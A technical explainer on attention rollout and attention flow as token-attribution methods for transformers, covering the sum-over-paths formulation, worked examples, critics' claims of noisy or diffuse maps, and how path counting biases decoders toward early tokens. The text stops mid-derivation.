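# Noisy and diffuse attribution maps from summing attention over all paths

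## Attention rollout and the sum over all paths

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token (a word or a piece of a word) contributed to a given output of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it together with a related method, attention flow. In every layer, a transformer computes numbers called attention weights when it combines information from different parts of its input. Both methods merge the weights of all layers into an attribution map, which gives each token a score for its estimated contribution to the output.

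Rollout is still used, for example as a baseline for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). Critics object that its maps highlight too many tokens, the wrong tokens, or much the same tokens whatever the output. These objections concern how rollout scores a token. It adds up the weights of every path by which information from that token could have reached the output, and a deep transformer has an enormous number of such paths.

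### Tokens, layers and attention weights

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vectors in a stack of layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is the state of that position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the original design, with stacks of six layers. Later models are deeper. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model on which *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tests several attribution methods, has 28 layers.

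Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention block. The block runs several attention heads in parallel, eight in the original design. For each position, a head computes how well that position's state matches each state it may draw on. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head applies a learned linear transformation to the states and takes the weighted sum of the transformed states.

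For n tokens, one head's weights form an n × n attention matrix. Row i contains the weights with which position i attends to each position, and every row sums to one.

The attention block and the feed-forward network each add their output to a token's incoming state instead of overwriting it. The residual connection is the direct copy of that state to which the output is added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each position as a stream that runs through the whole network while successive blocks add vectors to it. This matters for attribution because a token's own information reaches later layers at its own position even where the token hardly attends to itself.

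Transformers come in two main forms, encoders and decoders. In an encoder, every position may attend to every other, before or after it. Google's BERT, the subject of much of the early research on attention, is an encoder. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and its prediction at each position must not depend on later tokens, so a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask sets the match scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights, and thus every entry above the attention matrix's diagonal, exactly zero. Most current generative language models are decoders.

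In both forms, the model usually computes a prediction from the final state at a single position. A BERT classifier uses a special marker token at the start of the sentence, and a decoder uses the last token of the prompt to predict the next one. An attribution map for such a prediction is therefore a single row of numbers, one for each input token.

### What the maps are for, and the rival ways to make them

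Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction into contributions from individual input features. They separate it from interpretability, which is a property of a whole model, and from causal analysis, which studies how intervening on a feature would change the prediction. For language models, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives a matching definition: one score per input position for one prediction, positive or negative if the method can distinguish tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. Rollout and flow cannot make this distinction because their scores are never negative.

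People who build or audit language models use attribution maps to find out what an answer was based on. Jin and colleagues give the example of a system that retrieves documents and answers a question from them, where a good map would show which of the retrieved facts the answer used. A map can do this only if the important tokens stand out from the rest.

The most direct way to get an attribution map is perturbation, which means removing or replacing a token, running the model again and recording how far the output moves. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls one version occlusion, which typically records the log-probability of a token the model generated. Perturbation requires at least one further run of the model per token, and a sentence with a missing token may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which can distort the measurement.

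Gradient methods avoid the extra runs. They compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input vector, and one common variant multiplies this sensitivity by the vector itself. Relevance propagation, a related method, distributes the output's score backward through the network, using rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. Both require a backward pass through the model, and a plain gradient describes only very small changes to the input.

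Rollout belongs to a family of methods called attention aggregation, which need neither gradients nor further runs of the model. They only do arithmetic on the attention matrices that the model already computed while producing its output.

These families often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a map has meaning only relative to them. Agreement between rollout and another attribution method is therefore fairly weak evidence that either is right. Rollout's assumptions concern how it turns attention weights into links and how it combines those links.

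### Why one layer's attention is not enough

The simplest attention-based map is the output position's row in the last layer's attention matrix. However, the weights in that row apply to states rather than input tokens, and by the last layer each state mixes information from many tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the blending in BERT. Using 21,723 tokens of text, they computed the size of each state's gradient with respect to every input token, then divided by the total to get each token's share. The median share of a position's own token fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the twelfth and last layer. A position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor, but some other token contributed more for 18% of the positions in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

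The states still keep a trace of the input word they started from. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer states back to input vectors, and for 93% of the states the nearest input vector was the correct one. A state can thus be recognisable as belonging to a certain word even when most of its content came from other words. An attention weight of 0.6 on the state above the word "key" applies to that whole mixture, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a weight of 0.6 on "key".

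Abnar and Zuidema saw a related symptom in a six-layer encoder they trained. Attention patterns differed visibly between positions in the first layers, but the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They attribute this to the deeper states having absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information. Scoring the input tokens requires tracing the weights back through every layer.

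### Rollout as a matrix product

In the first of rollout's three steps, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer. This gives one matrix W per layer, and each row of W still sums to one.

Abnar and Zuidema average over heads for simplicity, which treats all heads as equally important. Rollout can also follow a single head in a given layer, but heads cannot be treated as separate across layers because the feed-forward network mixes their outputs. Abnar and Zuidema therefore multiply that head's matrix by a rollout of the layers below in which the heads are merged.

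The second step brings in the residual connection. If V stands for the states going into a layer, and one ignores everything in the layer except attention and the residual copy, the states coming out are

V + WV = (W + I)V,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to two, so they halve the matrix:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

A(i, j) is the weight of the link from position j below the layer to position i above it. The formula gives half of each position's weight to the copied state and half to attention, in every layer and for every input. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, 2026) treat the one-half as a modelling choice. They write the matrix as (1 − λ)I + λW and estimate λ separately for each layer.

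The third step multiplies the matrices, with the bottom layer on the right because it acts first. For a model with L layers,

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁.

The entry R(i, j) is the rollout score of input token j for the final state at position i. For a decoder that predicts the next token, the attribution map is the last row of R.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that the scores are easy to interpret because a product of matrices whose rows sum to one also has rows that sum to one. The scores in a map are therefore shares of a fixed total, so one token's score can rise only if others fall. One can also think of rollout as a random walk that starts at output position i above the top layer and steps down one layer at a time, moving to each next position with probability equal to the link weight. R(i, j) is the probability that the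 walk ends at input token j.

Rollout assumes that attention blends the contents of states in proportion to its weights and that nothing else in the layer changes how much each state contributes. Biccari and colleagues note that this leaves out the normalization steps, the feed-forward networks and the learned transformations that attention applies to the states. They therefore use rollout to describe how attention passes information along, not to explain the model's predictions causally. The formula also has no term for the output, so for a given prompt, rollout gives the same map for every next token a decoder could predict.

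### The product as a sum over paths

A path is a chain of links, one per layer, from an input token to an output position. It may stay at the same position through a layer or move to another. Abnar and Zuidema define the weight of a path as the product of its link weights. If one link passes on 40% of a state and the next passes on 30%, the two together pass on 12%. Several paths connect the same token to the same output position, and the token's score is the sum of their weights.

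Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write out one entry for two layers and three tokens, the score of the first token for the final state at the first position:

R(1, 1) = A₂(1, 1)·A₁(1, 1) + A₂(1, 2)·A₁(2, 1) + A₂(1, 3)·A₁(3, 1).

Each of the three terms is one path. They differ in where the path stands between the two layers: at position 1, 2 or 3. With a third layer there are two intermediate positions to choose, k after the first layer and m after the second, and the entry becomes

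R(i, j) = the sum over all k and m of A₃(i, m) · A₂(m, k) · A₁(k, j).

Each additional layer adds one intermediate position to a path, so in an encoder with n tokens and L layers, n to the power L − 1 paths lead from any input token to any output position. For a ten-token sentence in a twelve-layer BERT, that is a hundred billion paths for each pair. The matrix product sums them layer by layer without listing them individually. Softmax never gives a permitted link a weight of exactly zero, so every path that the mask allows adds at least a little to the score.

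### Three tokens and two layers

A small decoder shows the sum at work. It has three tokens, a causal mask and two layers with identical attention weights.

| Position | Row of W (attention) | Row of A (attention and residual) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.55 |

The first token can attend only to itself. The second attends mainly to the first. In both layers, the third token, from which the model makes its prediction, attends to token 2 with weight 0.6 and to token 1 with weight 0.3. Someone who looked at either attention matrix alone would conclude that token 2 is the most important input.

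Six paths lead from the input to position 3 above the second layer:

| From token | Position between the layers | Link weights | Product | Smallest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 and 0.55 | 0.0825 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.55 |

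Adding the products for each token gives the rollout map (0.3525, 0.345, 0.3025). All three scores are close to one third. Token 1 scores slightly higher than token 2 because it has three paths and token 2 has two, even though each of token 2's paths has more weight than any of token 1's.

Multiplying out the square of A shows where the tie comes from. Since A = 0.5W + 0.5I, two identical layers give

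A² = 0.25·I + 0.5·W + 0.25·W².

A quarter of the total comes from the residual copy through both layers, and all of that goes to token 3. Half comes from paths that use attention in one layer and the residual copy in the other, where token 2 has a weight of 0.6 and token 1 has 0.3. The last quarter comes from attention in both layers. The third row of W² is (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). Token 1 is far ahead there because most of what position 3 receives from position 2 in the second layer came from token 1 in the first. Without the residual connection, this row would be the whole map, and token 1 would receive 81% of the weight.

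The terms of the expansion correspond to paths through the network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues decompose a simplified two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks into the same kinds of term: a direct path from input to output, a path through each layer's attention alone, and a path through both in succession. Each path through attention in the network also applies learned matrices that change the content, but rollout leaves these out and keeps only the attention weights.

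The attention weights alone cannot show whether the map is wrong to put token 1 first. The uncertainty is about the path of weight 0.12 from token 1 through position 2. After the first layer, rollout treats the state at position 2 as 40% token 1 and 60% token 2. The credit to token 1 is fair if position 3 attends to that state for the part that came from token 1, but if position 3 uses only the part that came from token 2, token 1 receives credit for information that had no effect. A single attention weight covers the whole state, so rollout has to divide it in fixed proportions. With two layers, each path through an intermediate position has one such division, while with 28 layers a path can have many in a row.

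### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow as an alternative way to combine the same links. It treats the network as a system of pipes. The matrix A still supplies the link weights, but each weight is now a capacity, the most that the link can carry, rather than a proportion of what arrives. An input token's score is the maximum flow between that token and the output position, which is the largest total amount that can pass between them when no link exceeds its capacity and every intermediate state sends out as much as it receives.

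The flow along a single path equals its smallest capacity, the bottleneck, whereas rollout would take the product of the capacities. In the example, token 1's three paths have bottlenecks of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Token 2's two paths have bottlenecks of 0.3 each, which also add up to 0.60. Token 3 has one path, with a flow of 0.55.

Addition works here only because no two paths from the same token share a link in a two-layer network, whereas paths in deeper networks do. Suppose the example had a third identical layer. Token 1 could then reach position 2 after the second layer either by staying at position 1 in the first layer and moving to position 2 in the second, or by moving to position 2 in the first layer and staying there. To reach position 3 in the third layer, both paths would need the same link of capacity 0.3. Each path has a bottleneck of 0.3, so adding them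 would send 0.6 through a link that can carry only 0.3. A maximum-flow algorithm from graph theory finds the largest total flow that the shared links can carry.

Flow and rollout respond differently to changes in attention. If token 2's attention row in the first layer changed from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so that it attended only to token 1, the rollout map would shift to (0.3825, 0.315, 0.3025). The flow scores would not change, because the links that changed are not bottlenecks. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as the stricter method, since it divides information exactly according to the weights, while flow computes the maximum that could have got through.

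The flow algorithm scores each token separately, as if no other token used the links, so its scores are not shares of a total either. In the example they add up to 1.75. Dividing them by that sum gives about (0.343, 0.343, 0.314), an even flatter map than rollout's. Tokens 1 and 2 now tie exactly, although the last token attends to token 2 twice as much as to token 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and found that both methods tracked the effect of blanking out tokens better than the raw attention of the upper layers did. They warned that under a causal mask both methods would favour the first tokens of the input.

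Rollout is more common than flow mainly because it takes less computation. Abnar and Zuidema put the number of operations on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure is for computing one row of the product, which is all that a single prediction needs. Doubling the length of a prompt therefore multiplies the work by four for rollout and by up to sixteen for flow, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues remark that this is why flow is seldom used.

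An all-path aggregation is any method that scores a token by combining all its paths to the output. Jin and colleagues add a third such method, effective resistance, which treats each link as a wire whose conductance is the link's weight. It measures how easily current flows from the token to the output through all paths at once. Each additional path lowers the resistance and so raises the token's score.

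## What critics mean by noisy and diffuse maps

The first tests of rollout and flow gave little sign of the later complaints. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder to read an English sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Grammar determines which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key", so a model that relies on "cabinets" will make the wrong prediction. The encoder had six layers with eight heads each and predicted correctly 96% of the time.

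For each sentence, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these blank-out scores with each attention map using Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order in which two lists rank the tokens. It is 1 when the orders match, about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when one reverses the other. These are the averages over 2,000 sentences, for maps computed at each layer:

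| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout improved with every layer it included. With all six layers it reached 0.71, against 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. Flow did about as well as rollout. In this experiment, raw attention produced the diffuse map because its weights were nearly uniform in the upper layers, while the patterns of rollout and flow became more distinct with depth.

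In the same table, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as much as the full rollout. First-layer attention applies directly to the input tokens, so reading it requires no tracing of paths. Abnar and Zuidema mention this exception only in passing, but it means that rollout does much better than raw attention in the upper layers and only slightly better than raw attention in the first. The results also varied a good deal between sentences, by about ±0.24 for the full rollout.

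The success did not carry over to a pretrained model. On 100 examples from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT used here to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These figures are hard to interpret because gradients are an imperfect guide to what matters. In the verb experiment, rollout correlated less with gradients (0.54) than with blank-out scores.

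Abnar and Zuidema called rollout the more focused of their two methods. Flow tended to spread its weight over the most attended tokens without separating them sharply. Rollout's focus seemed sensible to them in one example but less so in another. When they hid the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of … love" and had BERT predict it, only flow's weights agreed with the pronoun BERT ranked higher. They concluded that rollout's focus had not made it more accurate and that flow was more reliable.

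### From irrelevant tokens to diffuse maps

Later the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. They blamed its assumption that attention combines linearly from one layer to the next, and its failure to separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it. Their objection to rollout is about which tokens score highly. The blurred signal they also described comes from a cruder method that averages the attention of all layers.

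Rollout did better in Chefer and colleagues' measurements than their wording suggests. Most of their tests used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs in order of their scores, highest first, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. A good map makes accuracy fall early, so a lower area is better. Rollout scored 20.05, the last layer's attention 23.99 and their own method 17.03. Of the six methods, only theirs and a partial form of relevance propagation, which scored 19.64, beat rollout. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, rollout came second to their own method.

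They found a clearer failure in text when they applied BERT to film reviews and coloured each word by its score. In most of these heat maps, rollout put most of its weight on the separator, a marker that BERT's input format requires. These maps have very little spread, but their highest score is on a marker with no content of its own.

Chefer and colleagues kept the sum over paths. Their method multiplies matrices across layers, as rollout does, but first weights each layer's attention by gradients and relevance scores. They also tested a version without the product, which used only the last layer's weighted attention. It correctly labelled 78.32% of pixels as object or background, compared with 79.70% for the full method. Combining the layers helped a little once the links were better, so these results count against using raw attention weights as links and slightly in favour of summing over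 paths.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced the word "noise" to this criticism in *AttnLRP*, which proposes a form of relevance propagation for transformers. They write that rollout's attributions "exhibit substantial noise" and are not specific to individual outputs. Their main illustration is again a vision transformer, whose heat maps show a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They say the maps' low resolution causes this pattern. The checkerboard appears for almost every method in their examples, but it is especially strong for rollout, a gradient-weighted version of rollout, and a perturbation method called AtMan. It has no direct counterpart in language models because a line of text has no grid of patches.

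Besides images, Achtibat and colleagues drew heat maps for two language models, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, as the models answered questions about short passages. Judging by eye from the coloured text, they report "background noise" for both rollout and its gradient-weighted version. They also describe noise in gradient methods, but attribute it to the erratic gradients of very deep networks. "Noisy" therefore describes how a map looks, and several mechanisms can produce that look. Their benchmark, in which rollout did badly on language models, tests how well the maps rank tokens.

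In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call rollout's maps "noisy", putting the word in quotation marks and citing *AttnLRP*. Under the heading "More is Less", they argue that methods which aggregate all the attention may highlight so many tokens that a reader cannot tell which ones were influential. They describe such maps as diffuse and say that rollout "may" or "can" produce them. They suggest that over-squashing, over-mixing and softmax dispersion, three causes from the theory of deep decoders, "potentially" explain this.

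Lan and colleagues tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B. When they used it to rank the tokens of a passage, aiming to put the answer on top, it did only slightly better than random scores. They take this to suggest a tendency towards "diffuse or misleading attributions". The result supports "misleading" much better than "diffuse", because their ranking score depends only on the order of the tokens. A map that gives its top token 90% of the weight gets the same score as one that gives it 2%, if both order the tokens identically. Their other tests have the same limitation, because they use the map only to decide which tokens to mask first.

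From 2020 to 2025, critics complained first that the maps highlighted irrelevant tokens, then that they were noisy, and then that they were diffuse, but their measurements still tested how well the maps ranked tokens. Poor ranking is a serious fault, and Lan and colleagues have good evidence of it in a current kind of model. The claim that the maps spread their weight over too many tokens needs separate evidence.

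### Decoder maps with most of their weight on a few tokens

Some evidence from decoders suggests that rollout concentrates weight rather than spreading it. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed rollout for a range of models, including Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that begins every Llama input, and the pattern looked much the same for different texts.

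They explain this by attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute little content. Softmax weights must add up to one, so even when a position needs no more information from other tokens, its attention still has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to these sinks. Liang and colleagues found the effect weakest in the average of the layers' attention matrices, which corresponds to paths that use attention in just one layer. It was stronger in paths that use attention in two layers, and strongest in the full rollout.

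In the most recent version of the criticism, Jin and colleagues argue that all-path scores mostly reflect how early a token appears in the prompt. They correlated each map with the tokens' closeness to the answer position, so a negative correlation means that earlier tokens tended to score higher. For rollout, the correlation ranged from −0.54 to −0.91 across nine sets of prompts. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models.

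A preference for early tokens is a fault only if those tokens influence the answer less than their scores suggest. Jin and colleagues checked this by replacing tokens and measuring how much the answer changed. The size of the change was almost unrelated to token position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12. They did not test whether the bias shrinks under Abnar and Zuidema's proposed correction for decoders, which normalizes the weights by the number of tokens each position can attend to.

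### A measure for each complaint

Critics therefore make three different claims about these maps. A map is diffuse if its weight is spread over many tokens, misplaced if its highest scores fall on tokens that had little effect on the output, and unspecific if it hardly changes when the output or input it should explain changes.

Entropy measures diffuseness. For a map whose scores p₁ to pₙ add up to one, the entropy is

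H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

The entropy H of a map is zero when one token has all the weight, and its maximum is ln n, when all n tokens have equal weight. Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of tokens, which is easier to interpret. If ten tokens share the weight equally and the rest have none, the effective number is ten, however long the prompt is.

The three-token decoder from the previous section gives the following values for its last position:

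| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention of one layer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| Rollout over two layers | 0.3525 | 0.345 | 0.3025 | 2.99 |
| Flow over two layers, rescaled to sum to one | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.314 | 3.00 |
| Product of two layers without the residual connection | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.69 |

With three tokens the maximum is 3, so the rollout map is almost completely flat. The flow map is slightly flatter, which fits what Abnar and Zuidema saw in their encoder.

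In the last row, which leaves out the residual connection, two layers give a sharper map than one, so multiplying attention matrices does not by itself flatten a map. Rollout is flat here because it takes a weighted average over paths that use attention in neither layer, in one or in both, and each of these three groups gives the most weight to a different token.

The effective number grows with the length of the prompt, so 40 effective tokens would be a lot in a prompt of 50 tokens and very few in a prompt of 5,000. Dividing by n makes prompts of different lengths comparable. The effective number also depends heavily on whether one counts attention sinks. If the first token in a 100-token prompt has 90% of the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective number is about 2.2, which is a very sharp map. Dropping the first token as meaningless and rescaling the rest raises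 the number to 99, the most diffuse map possible for the remaining tokens.

This could reconcile much of the disagreement between the critics. Liang and colleagues describe maps with nearly all their weight on a few tokens, while Lan and colleagues expect maps that highlight too many tokens. Both descriptions can fit the same map if the first includes the sink and the second covers only the rest of the text. When Liang and colleagues blanked out the largest values of their matrices, structure that the sinks had hidden became visible. The remaining weight therefore need not be as uniform as in this invented prompt, and how spread out it is in a given model has to be measured.

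The natural measure of misplacement is the rank correlation between a map's scores and the effects of removing or replacing the tokens. Abnar and Zuidema used it in 2020, and Jin and colleagues later used it on decoders. In the later tests, rollout's average correlation was 0.32 for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, far below its 0.71 in the six-layer encoder. The two experiments used different models, tasks and ways of disturbing the tokens, so the causal mask may be only part of the reason for the gap. Still, the drop shows that the favourable result from 2020 cannot be assumed to hold for the decoders that people mostly use today.

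Measuring whether a map is unspecific requires comparing at least two maps. A simple measure is the share of the total weight that must move to turn one map into the other, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that give weight to none of the same tokens. In the three-token example, if a different input made token 2 attend only to token 1 in the first layer, that would move 20% of token 2's attention in that layer but only 3% of the weight in the rollout map.

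Rollout produces the same map for every candidate output on a given input, because its formula has no term for the output. Chefer and colleagues therefore left it out of their test of explanations for a chosen class. They found a similar problem outside attention methods. Older forms of relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for every class, even though their formulas take the class into account.

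Liang and colleagues tested whether attention maps differ between inputs by training an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from. They trained it on maps from several models, then showed it maps that another model had produced for the same texts. When that other model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text from 27.9% of the rollout maps and 76.5% of the maps built only from paths that use attention in exactly three layers. Rollout evidently obscures differences between texts that are present in some of the paths it sums. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how specific maps are to their texts, because it also falls if two models produce different maps for the same text.

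### Sharp and wrong, diffuse and right

Spread and ranking can vary independently. In the table above, rollout and the product without the residual connection both rank the tokens in the order 1, 2, 3. Suppose blanking out the tokens showed that their effects follow the same order. Both maps would then have a rank correlation of 1, even though rollout is diffuse and the two maps have different numbers of effective tokens (2.99 and 1.69).

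Now suppose the effects ran the other way and token 3 mattered most. Both maps would score −1, but the sharper one would probably mislead readers more, because it assigns 81% of the weight to the least important token. The diffuse map's three scores are nearly equal, so a reader might at least hesitate to trust their order.

Raising every score to a high power and rescaling the results to sum to one is an easy way to make a map less diffuse, and higher powers concentrate the weight further. The tokens stay in the same order, so this cannot correct the rank of a token that was placed too high or too low. A method that produces cleaner-looking maps than rollout therefore also needs evidence that its ranking is better.

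Real models also produce maps that score the right token highest but give too much weight to others. Achtibat and colleagues found that, on Mixtral, gradient-weighted rollout gave its highest score to a token in the correct answer for 91% of their questions, but the tokens with positive scores overlapped poorly with the full answer. They attribute the poor overlap to background noise. A reader could use such a map to find the single most important token, but it would greatly overstate how much of the passage the model relied on.

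## Why many weak paths can outweigh one strong path

In the three-token decoder, token 1 scored higher than token 2 because it had one more path, although token 2's best path was stronger (0.18 against 0.15). With two layers, the tokens have similar numbers of paths and the effect is small. In a decoder with 28 layers, one token in a prompt of ordinary length can have 10²⁶ times as many paths as another.

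### Counting paths in a decoder

Because of the causal mask, a path on its way up through a decoder's layers either stays where it is or moves towards the end of the prompt. A path from a token d positions before the answer position has to cover those d positions in L layers, and the only choice is how many to cover in each layer. The number of ways to do this is

N(d) = C(d + L − 1, L − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For token 1 in the example, d and L are both 2, and C(3, 1) gives its three paths.

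The last token has only one path, which stays in place in every layer. With 28 layers, the token before it has 28 paths, because the single move can happen in any layer. A token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷ paths.

In an encoder, every input token has the same number of paths to the output, so the number of paths alone gives no token a higher score. This may be one reason rollout and flow did well in the encoder that Abnar and Zuidema trained.

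Jin and colleagues credit the counting argument to *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), in which Barbero, Banino and colleagues drew a different conclusion from it. Barbero and colleagues proved an upper limit on how strongly a decoder's final state can respond to a small change in an input token. The limit is a sum over weighted paths, so they argue that information from early tokens has more opportunities to survive. Their proof assumes that the attention weights stay fixed when the input changes, and it replaces each normalization step with a constant. If all L layers also share one attention matrix W and the constants have suitable values, the limit is an entry of (0.5W + 0.5I) to the power L, which is the rollout score.

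In that special case, rollout gives the maximum influence a token could have. The actual influence may be much smaller, because each path contributes a vector and vectors can partly cancel. If a million equally long vectors pointed in random directions, their sum would typically be about a thousand times as long as one vector, but rollout would assign the token a million times the weight of one path.

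### When every link is equally strong

Jin and colleagues isolate the effect of the number of paths by considering a decoder in which every link has the same weight c. No path is stronger than any other, so the tokens' scores can differ only because of the network's layout. Their Proposition 1 gives the scores for a token at distance d when the decoder has at least two layers.

Every path has L links and thus a weight of c to the power L. The rollout score is this weight times N(d), and writing out the number of paths shows how fast it grows:

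N(d) = (d + 1)(d + 2) … (d + L − 1) / (L − 1)!

For distances d much larger than L, this grows like d^(L − 1), or d^27 in a model with 28 layers. In that model, increasing the distance from 100 to 200 positions multiplies the score by about 25 million.

Attention flow grows much more slowly, because most of these paths share links. From the source token, d + 1 links lead to positions that can still reach the answer position, and each carries at most c, so the flow is at most c(d + 1). A set of d + 1 routes reaches this limit, one for each position from the source to the answer position. Each route moves to its position in the first layer, stays there until the last layer and then moves to the answer position. These routes share no links, so each can carry the full c, and the maximum flow is exactly c(d + 1).

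The same routes give the result for effective resistance. Each route is a chain of L wires, each with conductance c, so the chain has conductance c/L, and the d + 1 routes in parallel have conductance c(d + 1)/L. The rest of the network can only increase this total, but all current must leave the source through its d + 1 links, which together have conductance at most c(d + 1). The effective-resistance score is therefore within a factor of L of the flow score.

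A method that scores each token by its best single path gives every token the same score. The table shows the scores for 28 layers as multiples of the last token's score:

| Distance from the answer position | Rollout | Attention flow | Best single path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | about 3.5 × 10⁸ | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²⁷ | 101 | 1 |

These scores also show how counting paths affects the spread of a map. In a prompt of 101 tokens, the rollout map would give 22% of its weight to the first token and 92% to the first ten, and its effective number of tokens would be about 11. The flow map would be diffuse, with only 2% of its weight on the first token and an effective number of about 84. Counting paths explains why rollout might favour the wrong tokens, but with this many layers it makes the rollout map concentrated rather than diffuse.

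### How real attention differs from equal links

The links in a real rollout graph cannot all have equal weight. The weights into each position sum to one, so the second position splits that total between two links, while the hundredth splits it among 100. The residual connection also puts at least half of the total on the link that stays at the same position. Jin and colleagues therefore describe equal links as a "structural null", a baseline for what the layout alone would produce, and not as a model of attention.

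In a two-layer model with a 100-token prompt, where each position attends equally to every token it can see, the first token's rollout score would be 100 times the last token's if every link had equal weight. With the actual rollout formula, the last token gets 25.5% of the weight, mostly through the residual connection. Among the other tokens, earlier ones still get more weight, with 1.8% for the first token, 0.7% for token 50, and 0.5% for token 99.

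For attention flow, the layout matters even when the links are unequal. All flow has to enter the answer position through the links of the last layer, and flow from a given token can use only the links from its own position onwards. For a source token s and an answer position t, this gives

flow(s) ≤ A_L(t, s) + A_L(t, s + 1) + … + A_L(t, t).

The limit on attention flow to a token is a sum of last-layer attention weights, and each step towards the start of the prompt adds another weight to the sum. Softmax weights are positive, so the limit is higher for earlier tokens, whatever the text. Jin and colleagues report that the flow equals this limit in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Attention flow in this model therefore depends only on the last layer's attention, although it is meant to combine all the layers.

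The same result implies that the flow map is diffuse for every input and that its ranking of the tokens doesn't depend on what they are. The first token's score is exactly 1 because the row sums to one, and the last token's score is at least 0.5 because of the residual connection. No token can therefore score more than twice as much as another. This keeps the effective number of tokens to at least 94% of the number in the prompt, so a 200-token prompt always has at least 188 effective tokens.

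A pilot experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that the number of paths alone does not determine the bias. They trained a four-layer transformer on similar retrieval tasks and computed effective resistance using attention weights as links. Its correlation with closeness to the answer position was −0.89. The correlation was only −0.16 when they instead used the measured sensitivity of each block's output to each of its input states as links, although the network had the same number of paths. They conclude that the bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, which determines how many of the paths carry much of it.

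### Splitting rollout by the number of attention steps

The expansion of A² in the three-token example grouped the paths by how many layers they use attention in. The same grouping works for L layers, where the product is

R = (1/2^L) · (W_L + I) · … · (W₂ + I)(W₁ + I).

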